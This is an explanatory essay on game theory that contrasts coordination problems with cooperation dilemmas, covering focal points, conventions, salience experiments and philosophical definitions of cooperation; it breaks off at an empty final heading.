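# Coordination and Cooperation in Games of Common Interest and Mixed Motives

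## What separates a coordination problem from a cooperation dilemma?

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. In a coordination problem, people have several workable arrangements and must all choose the same one. In a cooperation dilemma, also called a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, even though everyone would do better if all cooperated than if nobody did.

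Suppose two friends have agreed to meet at noon but forgot to say where, and they cannot reach each other. Each would happily go to the station or the market square, as long as the other goes there too. Neither has any reason to deceive the other, but they may still go to different places. Now suppose two flatmates have a filthy kitchen. Each would spend an hour cleaning if the other did the same. But each would rather leave the work to the other, and neither thinks the kitchen is worth cleaning alone, so it stays filthy. The flatmates know which outcome would suit them both, but each has a reason not to do their part.

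Most people would say that flatmates who clean the kitchen have cooperated. Whether the friends who both turn up at the station have cooperated depends on the definition. On a broad definition, cooperation means achieving available joint gains, which the friends have done. A narrow definition also requires that they overcome a temptation to defect, and the friends had no such temptation. A single activity can contain both kinds of problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperation as a field of AI research, uses driving as an example. Drivers need to know which side of the road people use locally. A driver waiting for a parking space would also let the cars behind go past if their drivers could promise not to take the space. The paper treats both as problems of cooperation.

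### Five games

A game in the technical sense consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered. If one flatmate cares about the other's free time, the payoffs should already include that concern, which may make the situation a different game. A player's best reply is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium when every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

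In the tables below one player picks a row and the other picks a column, at the same time and without talking. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell. The friends' problem looks like this:

| Meeting game | Station | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Square | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matches are Nash equilibria, since a friend who switches alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Flipping a coin is also an equilibrium if both friends do it, though they then miss each other half the time. Equilibrium identifies the outcomes that would hold once reached, but in this game it doesn't help the friends choose among them.

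Hi-Lo changes one thing. One of the matches is now better for both players:

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low with Low is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects Low gets 1 by matching it and nothing by choosing High.

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but have different favourites:

| Battle of the sexes | Opera | Boxing |
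|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Boxing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare alone would get 3 instead of 4, and so is both hunting hare, because one who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 2. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses the same payoffs for two generals who both think war undesirable. Each will prepare for peace if the other does, but a general who suspects the other of preparing for war does better to prepare for it too, so they can end up in a war neither wanted.

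The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of the five:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher first tried a game with this structure in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it 100 times. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, and in the only equilibrium each player gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

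### Greed and fear

Researchers label the payoffs in such games with four letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If hunting stag counts as cooperating, then in the stag hunt T is 3, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0.

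These payoffs distinguish two reasons for defecting, greed and fear. Greed is present when T is greater than R, because a player can then profit by exploiting someone who cooperates. Fear is present when P is greater than S, because a player who expects the partner to defect then does better to defect as well. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T minus R and fear as P minus S. The prisoner's dilemma then has greed of 2 and fear of 1. The stag hunt has fear of 2 but greed of minus 1, since a hunter who abandons a loyal partner does worse than one who stays. Greed can also occur without fear, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Each hopes the other will swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does.

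Much of the AI literature assumes that fear alone is enough to make a social dilemma. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists four conditions for one. R must exceed P, and R must exceed S. Twice R must exceed T plus S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be greed or fear. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) likewise requires only one of the two in its last condition. The stag hunt meets all four conditions, since R (4) exceeds both P (2) and S (0), twice R (8) exceeds T plus S (3), and there is fear.

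*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a review of experiments on intuition and deliberation, rejects that classification. It excludes the stag hunt from the social dilemmas, arguing that hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, so individual and group interests do not conflict. The disagreement over the label reflects a real difference, since better information about the partner can solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who becomes certain that the partner will hunt stag has no reason to chase hares, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma who becomes certain that the partner will cooperate still does better by defecting, which pays 5.

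It therefore helps to use "cooperation dilemma" only for games in which players gain by defecting even on a partner who cooperates, and "temptation to defect" only for T minus R, when this is positive. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), for example, counts both greed and fear as temptations to defect, so by that definition the stag hunt has a temptation too.

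### From common interest to conflict

Greed and fear describe what a player gains by a particular move, while an older way of sorting games compares what the players want. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that game theory had concentrated on pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and had no good account of situations that mix conflict with mutual dependence. He proposed a range from pure conflict to pure common interest and called everything in between mixed-motive games.

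Schelling illustrated the range from pure conflict to pure common interest with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of contact, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they pick the same station, the game is pure common interest and has the same structure as the meeting game. If both win by matching, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game has mixed motives and is equivalent to the battle of the sexes. In all three versions each man must guess what the other expects him to do, which is why Schelling insisted that the common-interest version is a genuine game of strategy.

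A game's type can be read from a graph that plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a pure common interest game, a line through any two different points slopes upward, because whatever is better for one player is better for the other. In pure conflict, every such line slopes downward. A mixed-motive game has at least one line of each kind.

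Schelling notes in a footnote that two players who rank all the outcomes identically can still disagree when chance is involved. Suppose both prefer A to B and B to C, but one likes B nearly as much as A, while the other likes it barely more than C. Offered B for certain or a coin flip between A and C, the first will take B and the second will take the coin flip. Strictly pure common interest therefore requires the payoff points to lie on one straight line. The meeting game and Hi-Lo meet this condition because both players receive the same number in every cell.

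The terms "coordination game" and "cooperative" can both mislead. Schelling used "coordination game" only for games of pure common interest. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) sorts games by their equilibria, which makes the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes coordination games as well. "Cooperative" is more misleading. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) adopt Schelling's division for AI systems that learn together, and they follow common practice in calling the setting where all agents share one reward "cooperative". No agent in that setting can profit at another's expense, so under a narrow definition, it involves no cooperation.

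### How common is each kind?

The smallest games, with two players and two choices each, can be counted if their payoffs are replaced with ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with no ties. Each player can order the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 (24 × 24) combinations. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) explains how to remove the duplicates. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only relabels the choices, so every game appears four times, leaving 144 distinct games. Treating the two players as interchangeable reduces the total to 78.

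Rapoport and Guyer based a taxonomy on these rankings in 1966. Goforth and Robinson later arranged the 144 games in a 12 by 12 grid, with similar games next to each other. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) compares this grid to a periodic table. Benchmarks for language models now take test problems from the grid. One of them, *TMGBench* (2024), reports that 108 of the games have one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none unless the players randomise.

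Dafoe and colleagues use the grid to argue that opportunities for cooperation are nearly everywhere, since the vast majority of the 144 games contain some common interest. In pure conflict, one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's, so fixing one ranking fixes both. That leaves 24 of the 576 combinations, or 6 of the 144 games. Pure common interest requires identical rankings, which also gives 6 games. The other 132 have mixed motives.

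The count covers possible rankings, not how often people meet each kind of game. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in life too, but they present this only as a belief. The count also excludes games with ties, so the meeting game, Hi-Lo and the battle of the sexes are not among the 144. Allowing ties raises the number to 726, even when the players are treated as interchangeable.

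Common interest does not by itself create a coordination problem. *Review of Strategic Situations*, a set of university teaching tables, includes a game in which the players rank all four outcomes identically and each has a choice that is better whatever the other does. They can reach the best outcome without considering what the other will do. Four of the six pure common interest games in the grid have only one equilibrium, like this one, so only the other two pose a coordination problem.

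### Two different tests

We can ask of any game whether the players' interests are fully aligned and whether anyone is tempted to defect. These are different questions, but they are easy to confuse because answering either one is enough to classify the two most familiar examples. The table answers both for all five games. Its last column shows what a player gains by abandoning a partner at a matched outcome, which in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation.

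| Game | Interests fully aligned? | Gain from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting game | Yes | −1 |
| Hi-Lo | Yes | −2 from High, −1 from Low |
| Battle of the sexes | No | −2 or −1 |
| Stag hunt | No | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | +2 |

The meeting game has full alignment of interests and no temptation to defect, while the prisoner's dilemma has the temptation but not the full alignment. The stag hunt has neither. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if the partner also hunts hares, but the partner gets 0 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hares. This conflict of interest makes the stag hunt a mixed-motive game, even though neither hunter can gain by deserting a partner who is hunting stag.

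If a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the cooperator loses by it, one payoff rises while the other falls, so their interests cannot be fully aligned. Temptation of this kind therefore guarantees mixed motives, but mixed motives can exist without it. A definition of cooperation that requires temptation thus excludes both the friends at the station and two hunters who distrust each other, have partly opposed interests, and bring down the stag anyway.

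Some of the disagreement about the stag hunt comes from a weaker definition of alignment, which requires only that the players share a favourite outcome. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses this definition to divide the 78 games into 21 "no-conflict" games and 57 conflict games. The stag hunt is one of the 21, and *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) also places it in a no-conflict class. Only 3 of the 21 would pass Schelling's test, which covers every pair of outcomes, not just the top one.

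An exercise in Bruns (2018), which turns one game into another by swapping the ranks of outcomes, shows how demanding Schelling's test is. Swapping T and R in the prisoner's dilemma makes mutual cooperation pay 5 and exploiting a cooperator pay 3. This removes the greed and produces a stag hunt. Swapping P and S as well gives a lone cooperator 1 and mutual defectors 0. This removes the fear, so cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. Bruns calls this game Concord and describes it as fully aligned. By Schelling's test it still has mixed motives, because if exactly one player defects, each would rather be the defector, who gets 3, than the cooperator, who gets 1. In a symmetric game, this disagreement disappears only when S equals T. The meeting game satisfies this condition, since the friend at the station and the friend in the square both get nothing.

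## Why is coordination hard when everyone wants the same thing?

Ann and Ben, the two friends who forgot to name a meeting place, both want the same thing. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability p that Ben will go to the station. Her chance of meeting him is then p if she goes to the station and 1 − p if she goes to the square. She should choose the station if p is above one half and the square if it is below. This rule is sound, but she can't use it to work out p.

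Ann could try to work out where to go by putting herself in Ben's place. Ben will go to the station if he thinks Ann is more likely than not to go there, so Ann has to guess what Ben guesses about her. His guess depends in turn on what he thinks she expects of him. Schelling describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and face the same regress. However many steps they reason through, each person can conclude only that they should go where the other is going.

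Perfect rationality does not solve the friends' problem, even if each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Ann can justify going to the station because she expects Ben to go there, and she expects that because he expects her there. She can justify going to the square in the same way. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) explains that a prediction of what every player will do can be believed by all of them and still come true only if it is a Nash equilibrium. When a game has a single equilibrium, rational players therefore have only one outcome to expect. The meeting game has two equilibria in which the friends meet, and a prediction of either one would come true if both friends believed it.

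The payoffs give the friends no reason to prefer the station or the square, since swapping the two names leaves the table unchanged. If the friends treat the places alike, they can only choose at random, and with ten possible meeting places they would meet only one time in ten.

### Focal points

Schelling argued that people coordinate by using information that the payoff table leaves out. "Station" and "square" are interchangeable labels in the table, but the friends know both places. If the station is the obvious place to meet, and each friend thinks the other will find it obvious too, then p is high and best-reply reasoning now selects the station. Ann doesn't have to like the station to go there, as long as she expects Ben to go there too. An option that stands out to all players in this way is called a focal point.

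To test whether people can coordinate without communicating, Schelling gave a set of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. They had to match one another's answers, and most of the puzzles had no answer that was inherently better than the others.

| Task | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
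| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if all name the same | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles as your partner does | 36 of 41 divided it equally |

Two respondents drawn at random would both have ticked the upper left corner about a third of the time, while two people ticking squares at random would have agreed one time in sixteen.

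In the best-known puzzle, Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling noted that the choice of place might reflect his sample, since the people were from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might have chosen a different place and met just as reliably.

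A prominent option can be useless for coordination if there are several like it. A couple who lose each other in a store can't count on meeting at the lost-and-found counter if there are two. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, people had to find each other in a landscape with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. Recognising which feature is unique takes some imagination, and Schelling wrote that "poets may do better than logicians at this game." The relevant feature also changes with the players. Two mathematicians lost in an irregularly shaped area might think of meeting at its centre of gravity, but ordinary people would not.

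### From one success to a convention

Suppose Ann and Ben do meet at the station, and the following week they again forget to name a place. They now have a reason to choose the station over the square, because they met there last time. Precedent is one of the clues on Schelling's list, and unlike the others, it comes from coordination itself. A lucky first meeting makes a second more likely, and the second strengthens the expectation of a third, until after a few weeks both friends go to the station without thinking about it.

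The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory on this in *Convention* (1969). Many of the central ideas go back to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), as Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. Hume's example was two men who row a boat in time with each other, although neither has promised the other anything.

Lewis's definition applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The side of the road on which people drive is the standard example, taken here for Britain. The regularity is a convention if five things hold in almost every instance of the situation:

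1. Almost everyone conforms. Nearly all drivers in Britain keep left.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform. A driver approaching a blind bend relies on oncoming cars to keep to their own left.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers agree that it is good for all to keep to the same side and dangerous for some to keep left while others keep right.
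4. Given that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone prefers that any one further person conform as well. No driver wants an exception, and that includes an exception for herself.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that would have served. If almost everyone kept right, almost everyone would prefer that any further driver keep right too.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The endless chain of guesses that stumped Ann and Ben is not a problem here. Ann expects others to keep left, expects them to expect her to keep left, and gets the same answer however far she follows the chain.

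The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, but not easy to change. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967. A driver who had switched alone the day before would have risked a crash.

The fourth condition separates conventions from cooperation dilemmas. In the filthy kitchen, a flatmate would like the others to follow a cleaning rota and would like to be excused from it herself. She wants everyone else to conform, but not "any one further person", since that person might be her. A driver doesn't want to be excused from keeping to the same side of the road as everyone else. Police and fines help with speeding, but very few drivers need the threat of a fine to stay on the correct side. Together, the third and fourth conditions mean that a narrow definition of cooperation excludes almost all of Lewis's conventions.

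Precedent has a weakness, however, because past cases always fit more than one rule. Suppose Ann and Ben have met at the station three times, and it was raining each time. They may have been following the rule "meet at the station" or the rule "meet under cover when it rains". Both rules fit all three meetings, so on the first dry day the friends may go to different places. To extend a precedent, they must both notice the same resemblance between the old cases and the new one. Judging by its title, Sugden's paper bases such inferences on salience. If that is right, a convention still depends on a focal point, but the focal point is a rule instead of a place.

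### Trying to match and merely picking

Schelling's counts don't establish that people are skilled at coordinating. The 36 out of 42 people who chose "heads" may just share a habit of saying "heads" whenever anyone mentions a coin. To tell skill from habit, an experimenter needs a second group who answer the same questions with no reason to match.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) made that comparison in *The Nature of Salience*. One group gave whatever answers they liked, while the other tried to give the same answers as an unknown partner. When asked to name a flower, about a third of the first group wrote "rose", compared with about two-thirds of the second. When asked for any positive number, the first group chose 7 most often, but only about one in nine of them did so. Two-fifths of the second group chose 1, the same share as in Schelling's sample. The flower answers suggest that people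 who want to match choose an already popular answer more often. The number answers suggest that they can also switch to a different answer, in this case 1, which is unique because there is a lowest positive whole number but no highest.

The usual measure for comparing how well groups would coordinate is the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. Suppose ten people choose between two options and split eight and two. Each of the eight agrees with seven others, which gives 56 matches, and each of the two agrees with one other, which gives 2 more. Each of the ten could be paired with any of nine others, so there are 90 possible pairings, counting each pair twice. The index is 58/90, or 0.64. In general, the index for a group of n people is the sum of m(m − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1), where m is the number of people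 who chose a given option.

Schelling's coin question scores 0.75 by this measure, compared with an average of 0.5 for random answers. But 0.5 would be a high score with ten options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. An adjusted score of 1 means that people matched as often as they would by chance. The group that split eight and two has an adjusted score of 1.29.

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, tested whether people match more easily when they have fewer options. In their study, 100 students at the University of East Anglia answered questions in 16 categories, half of them with a free choice of answer and half with a list of five. The lists contained the five most common answers from a pilot, so they mainly left out unpopular ones.

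The lists usually did not help. For sports, the index was 0.85 with a free choice and 0.65 with a list, and for fruits it was 0.62 and 0.41. In six categories people matched significantly more often without a list, although four of those differences are significant only by a lenient statistical test. A list significantly improved matching in only one category, metals, where the index rose from 0.24 to 0.57.

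A second experiment by Hargreaves Heap and colleagues looked for the reason. They asked people to apply a particular rule to the same categories, such as choosing their favourite, the best-known item or the odd one out. Each rule would have produced more matching with a list than without one if everyone had used it. But people used a mixture of rules, and the mixture changed when they saw a list. Students in Norwich most often wrote London when asked to name any city, but most often chose Norwich when both cities appeared on a list of five. Both cities were reasonable focal points, so people can fail to match even when each has a good reason for their answer, if the reasons come from different rules.

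### Reasoning in levels

One economic theory explains how players escape the regress without any special talent for finding focal points. It assumes that people reason to different depths. A level-0 player ignores the partner and picks whatever appeals. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0, guesses what such a person would pick and chooses the same. A level-2 player assumes the partner is at level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players can believe they face a mixture of lower levels. Mehta and colleagues used the term "primary salience" for an option's appeal to someone who is merely picking. An option has secondary salience for someone who expects others to follow primary salience.

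In a matching game, players at level 1 and above all make the same choice. If Ann is at level 1 and thinks people are most likely to pick the station, she goes there. A level-2 player who expects to meet someone like Ann goes there too, and so does everyone at higher levels. This holds even if only 30 per cent of people would pick the station, as long as the players agree that no other place would attract more. The regress ends because the bottom level does not depend on any guess about anyone else.

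The rival account is team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?", looks for a rule that would serve both if both followed it, and then does their part. One such rule is "choose the odd one out", which can single out an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

The two accounts make different predictions, which Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). They gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options and asked some to simply pick one, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to coordinate with a partner. If people coordinate by reasoning in levels, coordinators should choose as the guessers do, because a level-1 player only tries to guess what someone else would pick. If they use team reasoning, coordinators can settle on an option that few guessers would name.

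One list in Amsterdam was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim is the least famous of these cities and the only one that is not a capital. Only 17 per cent of guessers expected others to pick it, but 44 per cent of those trying to coordinate chose it. This is strong evidence against the levels account, because a player who reasoned from what others would pick had little reason to choose Mannheim. One list in Nottingham was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, with Calais as the odd one out. On that list, 51 per cent of guessers named Paris, and 61 per cent of coordinators followed the popular pick, as the levels account predicts.

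The pattern held more widely, with the Amsterdam experiment supporting team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supporting cognitive hierarchy theory. It would be a mistake to conclude that the Dutch and the English think differently, because the two sites used different lists. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. They also saw a skill in this. Most people at each site used the same method as one another, so they had coordinated on a way of finding focal points as well as on the answers. (The same lists have a second career as a test for language models, in work by Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*.)

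In some versions of the levels account, the level-0 player chooses at random instead of picking what appeals. This doesn't help Ann in the meeting game, because a partner who chooses at random is equally likely to be in either place. It does help in Hi-Lo, where High has a higher expected payoff than Low against such a partner. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) reports experiments that looked for people who reason this way. Harder coordination tasks produced some choices that fit this reasoning, but they were a minor feature of the data.

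Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) are less impressed by people's skill in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They offered pairs of students at the University of California, San Diego, $5 each for choosing the same item from a set of three. The items were on cards, which the students shuffled so that nobody could use a rule such as "take the first one". One set contained two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Among those trying to coordinate, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. Another set contained Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai. The odd one out was just as obvious, but only 38 per cent chose it, while 33 per cent chose Lincoln and 29 per cent Washington.

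The students could see the difference. When the experimenters told another group to find the item that differed from the rest, 92 per cent chose Shanghai. Similarly, in a mixed set that included Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, 80 per cent picked Tianjin when told to find the odd one out, but only 22 per cent chose it when trying to coordinate. Famous items seem to have led people to ask which one others would think of, even when that question had no clear answer. Gneezy and Rottenstreich interpret this as a switch from team reasoning to reasoning in levels. They don't dispute the Mannheim result, but they suspect that more than 44 per cent would have chosen Mannheim if the other places on the list had been obscure too.

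The students who chose among Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai matched about a third of the time, no better than they would have by drawing cards at random. Neither partner could have gained at the other's expense, and promising to cooperate would not have helped, because both already wanted to. They needed a shared expectation about which card to choose, and wanting the same outcome was not enough to create one.

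## Does cooperation require a temptation to defect?

Suppose two of the students in San Diego had both picked Shanghai. They would have cooperated on the broad definition but only coordinated on the narrow one, because neither had a temptation to defect. Several philosophers would want to know what the students intended before calling it cooperation or coordination.

### The broad definition

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation broadly. They say a problem of cooperation arises when agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In a footnote, they define cooperation more exactly as taking a Pareto-superior set of actions when a Pareto-inferior set was possible. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. By this definition, players who could not have ended up with anything worse had no opportunity to cooperate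 or to fail to.

The two friends who meet at the station have cooperated by this definition, since they could have missed each other. Two players who both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also meet the definition, since they get 3 each and could have got 1 each. If only one of them defects, the payoffs are 5 and 0. That outcome is not Pareto-superior to any other, because the player who gets 0 would do better in every other outcome. Two players who both choose Low in Hi-Lo also count as cooperating, since they get 1 each rather than nothing, although they could have got 2 each.

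Dafoe and colleagues even describe a cooperation problem that has only one equilibrium and in which nobody can be exploited. Two researchers, Carla and Dev, each choose between problem C and problem D. Carla prefers C whatever Dev does, and would like him to work with her. Dev is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If he knows what Carla prefers, he chooses C and they both get their best result. The only obstacle is that he may not know, in which case he may choose D and they end up working apart.

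Some psychologists similarly call coordination an elementary form of cooperation. They distinguish mutualistic cooperation, in which everyone gains by taking part, from altruistic cooperation, in which someone makes a sacrifice for others. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, in *Two key steps in the evolution of human cooperation*, argue that theories of how cooperation evolved have focused too much on altruism. In their account, the forms of cooperation found only in humans grew out of mutualistic collaboration, which began when people came to depend on foraging together. If that is right, a definition of cooperation that requires a temptation to defect may exclude the collaboration from which these forms evolved. But their account also includes social selection against cheaters, so early foragers presumably faced some temptation to defect.

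### The narrow definition

*Coordination / Cooperation*, a wiki page by Ruby on the LessWrong forum, defines coordination as separate actors jointly choosing their actions to get a good outcome, such as driving on the same side of the road. It defines cooperation as maximising collective value "despite the temptation of greater short-term individual gain" at the group's expense. The page does not apply this distinction strictly, since it adds that people also use "cooperation" for the stag hunt.

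Experimental economists also use the words this way. Tyran, in *Coordination Failure*, describes coordination and cooperation problems as related but distinct, and shows how a small change turns one into the other. Two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose B and 1 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Tyran calls this a coordination game. Raising only the payoff for choosing A against a partner who chooses B, from 1 to 3, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, which Tyran calls a cooperation game. T rises from 1 to 3 while R stays at 2, so the gain from defecting on a cooperator rises from minus 1 to plus 1.

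Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, drew a related distinction in international relations when asking why states with no government above them sometimes give up making decisions independently. In what he called a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, states that act independently end up with an outcome they all like less than another that was available. In a dilemma of common aversions, the states all want to avoid some outcome, such as radio stations drowning each other out, but disagree about the best way to avoid it. Stein called the solution to the first dilemma collaboration and the solution to the second coordination.

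According to Stein, coordination is self-enforcing, and states can achieve it through conventions. Collaboration more often leads to formal institutions because it needs ways to detect cheating and make states comply. Stein calls an arrangement self-enforcing only if breaking it harms the violator immediately and the harm comes from the breach itself, as when a driver switches to the wrong side of the road and crashes. By this definition, a treaty is not self-enforcing for a state that keeps it only because it fears how others would respond, even if the state never cheats.

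Stein treated both coordination and collaboration as forms of joint decision-making, so he did not support the narrow definition, though he is easily mistaken for someone who did. Snidal (1985) was more explicit in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*. He thought scholars were wrong to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and he counted coordination games among the other "cooperation problems". The prisoner's dilemma nevertheless kept its special status. Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* describes earlier writers as arguing that cooperation is harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and implying that such situations are more common and more fundamental in world politics.

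Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that cooperation requires conflict but not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. He contrasted cooperation with harmony, in which each actor's self-interested policy automatically helps the others, so no one needs to adjust. In his account, actors cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to what others want or are likely to want, and they do this only when they see their policies as actually or potentially in conflict. Governments that trade with one another seldom enjoy harmony, he argued, because industries hurt by imports demand protection, which imposes costs abroad.

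Keohane's condition is hard to apply to a couple who have lost each other in a store. Their interests do not conflict, but their plans do if one waits at the exit while the other searches the shoe department. Whether they cooperate when they adjust to each other therefore depends on whether the condition requires conflicting interests or only conflicting plans.

### Definitions based on intentions

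Two strangers adjusting their pace to avoid colliding on a crowded pavement may move exactly as two friends out for a walk do, but Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that only the friends are walking together. He takes the example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A common goal does not explain the difference either. *Searle vs Bratman on Cooperation* quotes the philosopher John Searle's point that people can share a goal, and know that they share it, without cooperating. Everyone on the pavement, for example, may want the crowd to keep moving and know that the others want the same.

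Bratman looks for the difference in people's plans. Suppose two people intend to travel together to Boston. Each intends that they both go, and intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, which rules out kidnapping the other. They intend their detailed plans to fit together, and they intend to respond to each other as they go. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only as long as the other does. Both can tell that all of this is so. Bratman argues that these conditions are enough for two people to act together, but he does not claim that they are necessary.

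Temptation plays little part in Bratman's account. He allows that the travellers' intentions may depend on each other because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. The first two reasons don't require anyone to resist a temptation, but the promises could hold the travellers to the plan if one of them later had a better offer.

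Bratman counts only some of the activities that people intend together as cooperative. In the work that introduced his notion of "shared cooperative activity", he also required a commitment to help one's partner. Coercion rules out cooperation too. Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation* repeats Bratman's example of Japanese troops and British prisoners of war building a bridge over the River Kwai. They might all intend to build it together, but the prisoners are not cooperating, because the troops are forcing them to work.

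Obligation is central to Gilbert's account of shared intention. She holds that two people who go for a walk together have made a joint commitment to intend the walk "as a body". Each owes it to the other to keep going, and if one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to object. Bratman (2008) notes that Gilbert does not regard these obligations as essentially moral. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she requires any adequate theory of shared intention to account for them. Her own theory allows two people to share an intention to take a walk even if neither still personally intends to take it.

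A joint commitment is especially useful when someone might be tempted to leave. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that people who expect to be tempted may start with a brief exchange ("Want to?" "Sure"), which entitles each to rebuke the other for not doing their part. But the commitment also binds people who never feel tempted.

Bratman doubts that acting together always creates obligations. He imagines partners who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, and who insist that they owe each other nothing. He argues that they could still play in a string quartet, because skill and compatible plans are enough to keep a quartet together. This seems right about quartets, though Gilbert's account better explains why the other players would be angry if the cellist walked out halfway through a concert.

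Both accounts work best for small groups. Thousands of demonstrators cannot fit their plans together in detail or know what every other marcher intends. The philosopher Cédric Paternotte therefore proposed a "minimal" kind of cooperation for crowds, with weaker requirements on what people intend and know. He also reintroduced payoffs by using game theory and defining this cooperation so that taking part must be rational. Paternotte later argued in *Joint Action* (2020) that several characterisations of acting together may be equally valid.

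### Why reserve the word for temptation?

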